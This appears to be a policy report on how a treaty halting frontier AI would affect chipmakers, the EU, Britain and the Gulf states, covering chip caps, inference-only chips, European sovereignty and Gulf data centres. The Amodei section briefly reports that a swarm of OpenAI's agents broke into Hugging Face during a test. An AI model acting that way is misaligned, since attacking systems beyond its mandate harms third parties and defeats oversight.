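Under the cap on chip production in MIRI's draft treaty, a limit of zero would be the harshest design for all four countries.

TSMC would lose the AI part of its high-performance computing business. It would keep its smartphone chips, which were 21 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, and its car chips, which were 4 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). But phone and car chips would not fill the plants TSMC is building for AI, and it expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 alone. SK hynix and Samsung could move some production from high-bandwidth memory back to ordinary memory, but the extra supply would push prices down. ASML could still service its machines and sell a few for phone chips. Japan's wafer makers would probably lose less than its toolmakers,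 since all chips need wafers.

A halt would also break contracts. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If governments forbade the sales, the company and its customers would have to argue over who bore the loss, and both might seek compensation from their governments.

Whoever already owned AI chips would gain, because nobody could build more. Most of these owners are American. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* (October 2026), Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States had computing power equal to more than 30 million H100s, while China had about 1 million and remote access to almost as much again in South-East Asia. American cloud companies could charge more for access to their chips while Taiwan and Korea lost the income from making new ones. An allied government would have good reason to object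 to that, even if it agreed with the halt.

### If governments capped the number of chips

If governments set a cap above zero, one natural level would allow only enough new chips to replace the ones that wear out. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, had 50 a year ago, and each chip lasts five years. Factories made at least 50 chips last year, but the world would need only about 20 a year to keep its stock at 100, so production would fall by about 60 per cent or more.

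ASML would probably do worse than TSMC under this cap. In the example, factories can already make 50 chips a year and would need to make only 20. They would have no reason to buy new machines for AI chips until the old ones wore out or production moved to a better process. Equipment makers depend on their customers' growth, so they can lose almost all their new orders while their customers still have a fair amount of work. Tokyo Electron would have the same problem. Sales of wafers and chemicals would fall roughly in line with chip production.

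Chipmakers could do well under a cap if demand for existing models kept growing. In the example, selling 20 chips at two and a half times the old price would bring in as much as selling 50 did before, with lower material and labour costs. Korean memory makers already profit from a shortage, and a treaty cap would also create one. Chipmakers would keep the extra profit only if governments gave them production permits for free. If governments auctioned the permits instead, most of the gain would go to treasuries.

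Allies would therefore fight over shares of the cap. According to 张, TSMC expects its second Arizona plant to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027 and is considering a site in Texas. Washington might want a large share of the permitted output to be made in the United States. Taiwan could then lose sales both because the total shrank and because its share of the total shrank.

### The hardwired pause

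Fithian is one of more than two dozen researchers who proposed a different design in early October 2026. Their "hardwired pause" would last perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, such as Nvidia's chips for large data centres, and would make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models but cannot practically train new ones, and makers could restrict the chips to models that had passed safety standards. Governments would register the existing training chips and retire them as the replacements arrived.

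Three of the researchers argued in Mint that governments could enforce this. Training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and few suppliers can help anyone build that many. Each ASML machine is so large that it takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The researchers propose controlling sales of chips, these machines and rare earths.

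For Taiwan, this could be the best of the three designs. TSMC could make inference-only chips, and retiring tens of millions of training chips would create a large demand for replacements. Orders might slow afterwards, because owners would have less reason to upgrade without new models. ASML could keep supplying approved factories, though under tighter control.

How much Korea would lose depends on which kind of inference-only chip becomes most common. Some would load any approved model from separate memory, as today's chips do, and would still need a lot of high-bandwidth memory. Others would have a single model built into their circuits. Taalas, a start-up, has made a chip of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and says it produces up to 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. These chips have much less need to fetch the model from separate memory, so the more widely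 they were used, the less high-bandwidth memory Korea would sell.

The Berkeley researchers expect a pause to favour such chips, which now go out of date whenever a better model appears. That would happen much less often during a pause. AMD could benefit, since it bought Taalas in August, according to the references in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). So could Broadcom, which worked with OpenAI on an inference chip called Jalapeño, and Samsung, if it agrees to make one for Anthropic. The information about Broadcom and Samsung comes from press reports relayed by the blogger alignmentmyth in *Did The Race Stop Being About Intelligence?* AMD and Broadcom are American companies and would rely on factories in Taiwan or Korea.

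Timing is the proposal's main problem. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put inference-only chips one to four years away and rated their feasibility as medium. It warned that some existing inference chips could probably be converted to training without much effort. If governments banned training chips now, the factories would nearly stop until good replacements were ready. Waiting for the replacements would let the stock of training chips keep growing, which would increase the danger of a quick secret training run.

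The researchers also warn that the developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. Most of those developers are American, so Taiwan and Korea could end up making chips that permanently favoured another country's AI companies.

All three designs would cost the Netherlands more if China did not take part. The researchers studied a pause that both the United States and China wanted. Fithian told Nautilus that suppliers could slow a superpower that refused, but would find it much harder to stop it. An allied halt would probably have to restrict more than EUV machines, because China also buys ASML's older immersion machines, which print with ordinary ultraviolet light through a film of water. China bought nearly two-thirds of the immersion machines ASML exported in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk. ASML expects China to provide about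 20 per cent of its sales this year, or roughly €9 billion, and a complete ban would put all of that at risk.

### What the firms and governments have said

The companies have talked about AI mainly as a source of orders. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he saw no sign of AI demand slowing, according to Toyo Keizai. SK hynix's forecast of a memory shortage lasting through 2030 does not account for a halt. Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, did admit that large customers were looking harder at the returns on their projects, Mediafax reported, but his comment was about profitability rather than safety.

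Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Taiwan did not. A person familiar with the pact told Korea JoongAng Daily that it was about trusted countries building supply chains for the whole life cycle of the AI industry. Signing suggests that both governments want a larger part in that industry, but it is weak evidence of how they would answer an American request for a halt, because the declaration does not address one.

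### Would the chip-making allies resist most?

The four countries would have an obvious reason to defect from a halt. Their losses would be large, easy to measure and concentrated in a few famous companies, whose workers and shareholders would know whom to blame, while the benefit would be spread across the world.

A country whose main interest is building frontier models has more to fear from a halt than one that makes chips, because a halt bans frontier development by definition, while chipmakers could still sell hardware for running existing models. Taiwan might accept a hardwired pause more readily than a government with an ambitious laboratory and no chip factories. Korea might accept a cap that kept memory prices high but reject one that gave most of the permits to plants in the United States. Much of the chipmaking countries' resistance would probably be bargaining over the design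 of the halt.

The chipmakers' leverage over a halt coalition would come from threatening to keep selling, whereas a supplier that nobody can replace normally threatens to stop. China would be a keen customer. Its leading memory maker, CXMT, can use only a fifth of its output of a generation of high-bandwidth memory that Korean firms began shipping in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Korean media have also reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance want long-term contracts for server memory from SK hynix and Samsung, with some asking for supplies through 2035.

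Washington can also make threats, because South Korea and Japan host American troops, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Taiwan is the least able to refuse, although losing its part of the supply chain would hurt the world most. It may also have a security reason to dislike a halt. Many Taiwanese see the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield", because other countries have a strong interest in protecting the factories they depend on. If a halt made those factories less important, Taiwan might worry that its allies would be less willing to defend it.

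The Netherlands probably has the most freedom to say no. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, no neighbour claims Dutch territory, and the Dutch government can rely on the European Union's support in a dispute with Washington. The Netherlands also stands to lose new orders under a cap that would leave Taiwan and Korea with much of their business. It is therefore more likely than Taiwan to hold out for payment or a looser limit.

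## Would the EU accept restraint led by Washington while it tries to build its own AI?

The EU would probably accept rules that slow frontier AI, but it would resist a halt that left the best permitted models in American hands. Its leaders spent the autumn of 2026 planning how to rely less on foreign technology, and a halt would forbid the most ambitious part of that plan. This judgment is based on what European politicians and companies said and planned between September and early December. They were responding to a call to slow down, so their likely response to a full halt is an inference.

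### What Europe buys from abroad

At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, German chancellor Friedrich Merz and French president Emmanuel Macron argued for digital sovereignty, the aim of not depending on foreign suppliers for essential digital technology. Merz said that sovereignty has costs but that dependence costs more, and Macron called the policy a refusal to be a vassal, according to Radio Evropa e Lirë's *Merz dhe Macron zotohen se do të luftojnë për “sovranitetin” digjital*. Both governments promised to choose software from the French AI company Mistral and its German partner SAP over American products. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, noticed an "awkward silence" there about threats from the United States.

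Europe relies on outsiders for almost everything that goes into AI. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that a briefing note for EU leaders in November 2026 listed computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software as areas of dependence. The note added that foreign investors often fund large, risky European projects because European investors can't. The Cypriot newspaper Philenews reported that the EU will probably miss its target of a fifth of the world chip market by 2030.

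Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says Europe pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). This is at best a rough guide to Europe's spending on American AI, because the total covers far more than AI and Mensch sells a European alternative. Spending on AI still has room to grow, since only 37 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, a figure that The Brussels Times attributes to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

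### Amodei's call to slow down, and Europe's answers

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer.

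This was much less than a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and his second essay, from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". It outlined a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. To lead Europe into a halt, Washington would have to go well beyond what Amodei, its best-known advocate of restraint, has proposed.

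Von der Leyen endorsed much of the idea within days. In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, she said the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on self-improving models. She offered to host the laboratories to discuss how the EU could help. She also announced joint work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

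Mistral has no plans to hold back its advanced models, and Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He accepted that AI agents can behave unexpectedly, but he saw this as a reason for better containment. He blamed the failures on particular American companies and saw no reason for Mistral to slow down because of them.

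Others suspected that the leading companies wanted to freeze their lead. David Sacks, an American who co-chairs Donald Trump's council of science advisers, was the bluntest, telling AI companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Amodei gave some grounds for the suspicion by arguing that under coordinated pacing, developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. That may reassure an American senator, but to people in Paris it sounds as though Mistral will stay behind.

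Amodei may be right about the danger, and his proposal may be a good one, even if it serves his own interests. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and he committed his own company to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But suspicion of his motives means that Europeans will look closely at who ends up ahead under any rules that American companies help to write.

Von der Leyen's support also required little of Europe, because almost all the companies she wants to slow are American. Suppose they are a year ahead of Mistral and a new American law halves their pace. If Mistral kept moving at the old speed, it would gain six months on them every year and catch up in two years, while Europe benefited from whatever safety the slowdown provided. That would be free-riding, and any French president would find it hard to give up. Under Amodei's second step, companies in all democratic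 countries would be asked to accept limits, presumably including Mistral.

### Build frontier models, or use other people's?

Europeans disagree about whether they need frontier models. In 2025 von der Leyen said that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", as the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform recorded. In September 2026 she said that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift. But she also said that Europe needs capabilities of its own, particularly for national security.

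Mensch answered on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". He rejected the popular comparison with the internet, where Europeans could do well by building on what others had made. Nobody owned the internet's protocols, whereas the owner of a closed AI model sets its price and decides what customers may do with it and which versions stay available. Without its own AI, Europe would get "second tier export versions", he wrote in a column for Le Monde, quoted in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He pointed to June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models and later restored it without Europeans having any say.

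Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, made an economic version of the argument. He told Politico that software firms already spend on AI models some of the money that used to pay engineers, and that this money leaves Europe if the models are American.

Caudron takes the opposite view in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, arguing that last year's models are good enough for most of what companies and governments do and that Europe should focus on using them well. He prefers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A European attempt to catch up would also depend on Nvidia's chips and often on American models. American law would still apply to these, so Washington could switch off the systems meant to make Europe independent.

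Caudron's argument is much more persuasive for office work than for security. Von der Leyen's main reason for slowing down was that models now in development will allow hacking on a new scale and that adversaries will soon have them. A hospital defending its network against such a model needs a newer model than last year's. Caudron's warning about chips is harder to answer, because Mensch's plans also depend on foreign chips.

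European customers don't always want European models either. The German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral for Chinese models, which its chief executive said halved costs and improved performance, according to DCNews. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said companies don't have to accept worse prices or performance for the sake of sovereignty, but Ecosia's account suggests that some do.

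Germany has moved some way towards Mensch's position. In early November its government published plans to become a "sovereign AI nation" and help create at least three leading European laboratories, both by 2030, while keeping industrial AI as one of its main goals. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said that no country could manage it alone, and that Europe was short of capital and computing power rather than talent.

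### How much money stands behind the ambition

EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Mensch, who urged them to invest, and from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who warns of the technology's dangers. Von der Leyen said afterwards that technological sovereignty would need "at least 500 billion euros" (Boursorama, 2026). That would pay for chip factories and computing capacity as well as advanced models (Report.az, *Costa*, 2026). Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU response to serious AI incidents. The leaders took no major decisions and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

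The Commission's most concrete plan is to build seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. It hopes to raise about €30 billion for them. If all of that went on Nvidia H100 chips at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, it would buy about a million. Aqib Zakaria estimated for ChinaTalk that the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million. Newer chips provide more computing power for the money, but buildings and electricity would use up much of the budget, so the gigafactories would still leave Europe far behind.

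Even this plan has stalled. Governments are arguing over how much the EU's 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness (Stanciuc 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). Their October summit ended without agreement on a proposed total of €1.62 trillion. Sweden's prime minister called it "too big and too expensive", and Merz said member states couldn't afford contributions on that scale, according to Fakti.bg's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*. Yet Merz's government wants three leading laboratories, which that budget might help pay for.

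In Dublin, von der Leyen promised the leaders a financing proposal for their summit in late November. On 25 November Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with a target of €50 billion, which she called a "sufficient starting point", according to Daily Sabah's *EU earmarks close to $55 billion for AI, quantum with new fund*. The fund would buy stakes in European technology companies, in quantum computing as well as AI. The Commission hopes to attract up to six private euros for each euro it puts in, but it will not present the details until February, according to UNN's *The EU plans to create a €50 billion fund*. If the €50 billion already includes the private money, the public share could be as little as €7 billion.

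The fund was still a draft on 2 December, when Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, gathered eight large European companies in Paris. Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. "We can win this race and we want to win it," Macron said, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Von der Leyen had called for slower frontier AI development in her September speech. In Paris, she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, so Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest. Macron conceded that the projects had no timelines or budgets yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026).

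### Would a halt freeze Europe's lag or stop it growing?

Whether a halt would leave Europe behind for good depends on where governments set the limit. If they set it at the level of the best existing model, Mistral could keep training until it caught up, which would end Europe's lag. Under MIRI's much lower limit, American laboratories could keep selling the large models they already have, but nobody could train another one. Mistral is raising capital to train "bigger and more powerful models", which that limit would almost certainly prohibit.

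MIRI set the ceiling low for safety, so Europe's interest in catching up conflicts with the purpose of the halt. A possible way round this is to let European governments run the best American models in their own data centres, which would narrow the gap without new training. But each extra copy would make theft easier, and the companies that own the models would want payment.

Europe's loss from a halt also depends on what would happen without one. Mensch says that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that his next generation of models will close the gap "very significantly". If he is right, a halt would come just as Europe was about to catch up, and Europe would lose a great deal. If the gap is widening, a halt would benefit Europe by stopping the leaders from pulling further ahead.

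The gap seems more likely to widen than to close. The Commission's new fund is a tenth of what it says Europe needs, and governments haven't agreed on how to pay for it. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the development of its successors, companies with the best models will pull away faster than before. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, which is impressive for a company that expects to take in about €1 billion in 2026, but its rivals are expanding too. The chance of catching up that European leaders are defending may be smaller than they admit in public.

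A halt would also spare Europe part of the cost of trying to build its own AI. To recover €500 billion over ten years, Europe would have to keep at home €50 billion a year that now goes abroad, about a fifth of Mensch's €260 billion. The true figure would be higher, because European suppliers would spend much of that money on staff, electricity and imported chips. A halt would not save the full €500 billion, because Europe would still want chip factories and data centres for running existing models.

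Most of Europe's industrial plans would also survive. Von der Leyen wants AI used in factories, hospitals, farming and energy grids, and narrow systems for this work would remain legal. Open-weight models would become more valuable because new American models would no longer surpass them every few months. Caudron's argument for using existing AI would be much stronger during a halt.

A halt would make it harder for Europe to replace American AI. At present, an American company that treats European customers badly risks them one day building or buying a European replacement. That threat would fade during a halt, and the owners of the best permitted models could keep their position for decades. Competition among the American owners would limit prices, but it would not help if Washington told all of them to restrict exports at once. A government that cares mainly about prosperity may find the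 halt attractive, while one that fears American pressure would see it as prolonging a dependence it had promised its voters to end.

### What terms might make it acceptable

No European government has said on what terms it would join a halt. Complaints and proposals from the autumn suggest some possible terms, and others can be inferred only from Europe's position.

| Possible term | What it would do for Europe | Basis |
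|---|---|---|
| Equal access to every permitted model | Prevent weaker export versions and sudden cut-offs | Mensch's complaints in ITPro; nobody has proposed it as a term of a halt |
| A vote on limits and exceptions | Keep the United States and China from changing the rules alone | Mensch's objection that "nobody asked our opinion"; the vote itself is an inference |
| A role for the AI Act's regulator | Let the EU's own AI Office check models sold in Europe | Help Net Security and InfoCom report claims that the Act qualifies the EU to lead or shape international rules; the treaty role is an inference |
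| Joint evaluation and a common response to incidents | Give Europeans first-hand knowledge of the risk | Von der Leyen in Help Net Security; Estonia and Finland in Boursorama; both outside any halt |
| Permission to catch up to the limit | End the lag | Inference |
| A guaranteed supply of chips for running models | Keep European services going if governments cap production | Inference |

Equal access would probably be the easiest of these for Washington to grant, since American companies want European customers anyway. It would be harder to grant for models that are good at hacking, which Washington might want to keep to itself and Europe needs for defence. A vote would be a bigger concession, because the United States would give up some control over its own companies. A role for the AI Office would be a small concession if the office only checked models sold in Europe, but a much larger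 one if it could inspect laboratories in California.

Europe can bargain for these terms because any coalition that wanted to limit chips would need ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines. The Paris meeting brought ASML and Mistral into one project, with the Dutch and French governments as hosts. If France and the Netherlands bargained together, they could make Dutch cooperation on chip machines depend on what the coalition offered European AI developers.

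EU members might disagree, however. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission could not agree to limits on their military or intelligence work on AI. France would probably hold out longest, because it has the continent's leading laboratory, Mistral, and a president who says that Europe can win. Countries such as Estonia, which has no comparable laboratory to defend and whose leaders have asked for protection against AI incidents, might settle for access and a say in the rules. Washington could be tempted to recruit such countries one by one, but without France and the Netherlands it would have neither Europe's main developer nor its chipmaking machines.

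## What do Britain and the Gulf states want from frontier AI?

Britain wants influence over frontier AI that foreign companies build, and the Gulf states want to earn money by hosting and financing it. A halt would probably hurt Britain less than France, which has a leading laboratory of its own. The Gulf's losses would depend on whether its new data centres could still get chips and tenants. These judgements are based on American rules, company announcements and press reports up to 1 December 2026, and any claim about how these governments would respond to a halt is an inference.

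### Britain hosts laboratories that others own

Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in the city. The profits go mostly to foreign shareholders, while Britain gets the salaries, the taxes on them and the companies that former employees start.

The ceiling on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty might change little in Britain, because these companies can train their models in data centres elsewhere. The treaty's restrictions on research would matter more, since Britain mainly hosts the companies' staff, many of whom look for better ways to build general-purpose models. Some could move to narrow work, which the treaty encourages. One example of such work is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of the company's scientists a share of the 2024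 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Others might leave for a country outside the halt.

Britain also wants American investment. In September 2025 Microsoft said it would spend $30 billion there by 2028, half of it on building cloud and AI infrastructure, and Google promised £5 billion over two years. Most customers of these data centres run existing software and models, so a halt would threaten planned expansion more than current business.

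The British government's own stake is small. It has set up a £500 million fund for start-ups to support "sovereign AI", according to ITPro. At 2025 prices, the whole fund would buy roughly 20,000 H100 chips, far too few to compete at the frontier. Start-ups that apply existing models to medicine or law could carry on during a halt.

Britain's most unusual asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, some of them before release. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Such tests give ministers early warning of what the models can do, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. A halt would leave the institute with no new frontier models to test, except any the coalition allowed for safety research. It could also give the institute a larger job as an inspector.

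On balance, Britain has more to gain from a halt than France or the Netherlands. It would get the same protection, its respected institution would still have work, and it has no national champion of Mistral's size or supplier of ASML's importance to give up. But it has little to bargain with, since a coalition could replace British inspectors with some effort, whereas it could not replace ASML. Britain might therefore accept a halt readily but have little influence over its terms, and its main request could be a permanent place for its inspectors.

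### What the Gulf states are building

The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus, planned for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres near Abu Dhabi. It is led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

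Sources disagree about what the $30 billion price covers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister gave a figure above $30 billion for the whole campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt. Reuters' version is more plausible. Nvidia's latest Saudi deal involves about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts (MW), and at that ratio the 5 GW campus would need 1.6 million chips. Even at the 2025 price of an H100, those chips would cost about $50 billion, excluding construction.

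Construction of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi has continued despite the war with Iran. In August, Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reported that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that the builder still expected to hand over capacity this year. But everything after the first phase is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites.

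Saudi Arabia's AI champion is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. The state oil company, Aramco, bought 49 per cent of it on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The deals it announced in October cover only 84 MW, most of which is still subject to final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

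| Project | Planned capacity | Agreed or under construction | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | 1 GW first phase | First 200 MW due in 2026 | Reuters, The National |
| Humain's chips from Nvidia | Part of 3 GW by 2030 | Up to 84 MW | 14 MW from late 2026, 70 MW from mid-2027 | The National, EnterpriseAM |
| Humain and DataVolt's campus at Oxagon | 360 MW in its first phase | 100 MW, of which the cloud company Nebius may rent half | From late 2027 | EnterpriseAM |

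Qatar started later. In December 2025 its new state-owned AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

Gulf governments also develop models, including the Emirati Jais and K2 Think, which the UAE offers to countries that cannot build their own. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion fundraising in 2025. These investors might do better under a halt than Mistral's owners would, because a halt would slow the two American companies' growth but also protect their lead.

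### How Washington controls the chips

All of these plans depend on American permission to import chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. G42 had already promised to remove its Huawei equipment.

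The UAE won easier access to advanced chips in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies can now receive the chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right for only 270 days, until about 10 April 2027 if the period began on publication. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Other buyers still need licences, and the July rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing similar.

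Another Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi (The Standard, 2026). Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but they had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

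Linked data centres count as one, so dividing the work among buildings does not avoid the limit. If a data centre's operator won't identify its customers, the supplier has to assume the worst about them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

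Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new rule does not stop allies from buying American chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the UAE among the rule's changes, but the July rule had already kept one. In practice, the Gulf therefore loses Chinese customers, and the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China anyway. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), Chiara Spina of the business school Insead says the UAE could profit from the scrutiny by running exceptionally safe data centres.

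The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to expand the Commerce Department's legal powers, because the department had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government.

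### The president's threat to overseas data centres

On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, then said they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He said China would otherwise "take all of them". WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reported that he had not told his staff about the idea. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) noted that the White House summary of the briefing described no mechanism and that only Congress can impose taxes.

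Days later, TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* still described it as only a threat. The National did the same on 26 November, and the businesspeople it interviewed saw an opening for Gulf companies.

The threat conflicts with Trump's policy. In July his administration made it easier for Microsoft, Oracle and six others to take chips to the UAE, and it has promoted the Abu Dhabi campus as an American partnership. The campus might escape a ban on building data centres abroad, since an Emirati company is building it, but a ban on operating them would be much worse for it. When the two governments announced the project in May 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would run the UAE's data centres, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. Either ban would also put Microsoft's and Google's plans in Britain at risk.

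### Would a halt leave the sites empty?

A halt would remove one kind of data-centre tenant, the laboratory that rents tens of thousands of chips to train its next model. If the owners of Stargate UAE wanted to recover $30 billion over five years, they would need $6 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff. If tenants had planned to use 40 per cent of the site for training and nobody else rented that share, the owners would be short by $2.4 billion a year.

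Running permitted models could fill much of that gap. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that the campus could serve "roughly half the world's population", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He was promoting the campus, but a halt would allow the business he described. Humain's cloud already serves Saudi ministries and companies, and the American software company Adobe is moving some of its image and video captioning there, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that the Emirati oil company ADNOC agreed in November to use OpenAI's systems to plan drilling and sales.

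The war may push the UAE the same way. Large training runs work best with the chips close together, so spreading a campus across the country to protect it from missiles would make it worse at training. It could still serve customers, which doesn't require one giant cluster.

Competition would be a bigger problem. American companies own far more chips than the Gulf states do, and a halt would free the ones they now use for training. The companies would compete with Gulf data centres for customers, so rents could fall even if those data centres stayed full. A cap on chip production might later push rents up again, but only owners who already had their chips would benefit.

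Most of the Gulf's planned chips have not arrived. If factories stopped making AI chips next year, Abu Dhabi might have one working part of its campus, and Saudi Arabia's Humain would have mainly substations and unmet targets. The hardwired pause, in which factories switch to chips that only run models, would suit the UAE and Saudi Arabia much better because they could fill their sites with the new chips.

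The power plants would be easier to reuse. A 1 GW plant running all year produces about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 5 per cent of the 173 terawatt-hours the UAE used in 2025. The solar plant that Abu Dhabi is building to supply 1 GW day and night could feed homes and factories instead.

### Could the Gulf host work that others ban?

A laboratory that wanted to keep building frontier models might turn to the Gulf states, whose governments have money, electricity and few political opponents. In the UAE, one man controls the AI company G42 and advises the president on national security, so a secret project would need few people's consent. Officials there are also considering whether to put data centres that hold sensitive military data inside mountains. They have good reason to fear Iranian missiles, but allies would find such sites hard to inspect.

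The approved chips would be enough to break MIRI's limit. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach it. At the same rate, 35,000 H100s would take about eight hours, and the GB300 is faster. But 35,000 similar chips would need a year or more to match today's frontier, going by Fithian's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

The United States has the most control over the future supply of chips. It could refuse to export new ones, let G42's special status lapse or extend the November rule from Chinese customers to anyone doing banned training. It also has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the campus, and the UAE is worried about a war.

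None of this would switch off chips that a Gulf government already held. Where Microsoft or Oracle runs the data centre, its staff would probably notice a large unauthorised training run and could stop it. Chips that G42 runs itself are a greater risk. Chips held by the Emirati armed forces are the greatest risk, because the July rule lets the forces buy chips without a licence and military work is secret.

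Gulf governments have little reason to take that risk while American chips and tenants keep coming. Al Otaiba said that the UAE was "not hedging", and a secret model would endanger a business meant to replace oil income. If a halt cut off their supply of chips, or if Trump carried out his threat and American companies left, the Gulf states would have expensive sites and much less to lose by letting someone else use them.

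## How could members win exceptions for their own companies?

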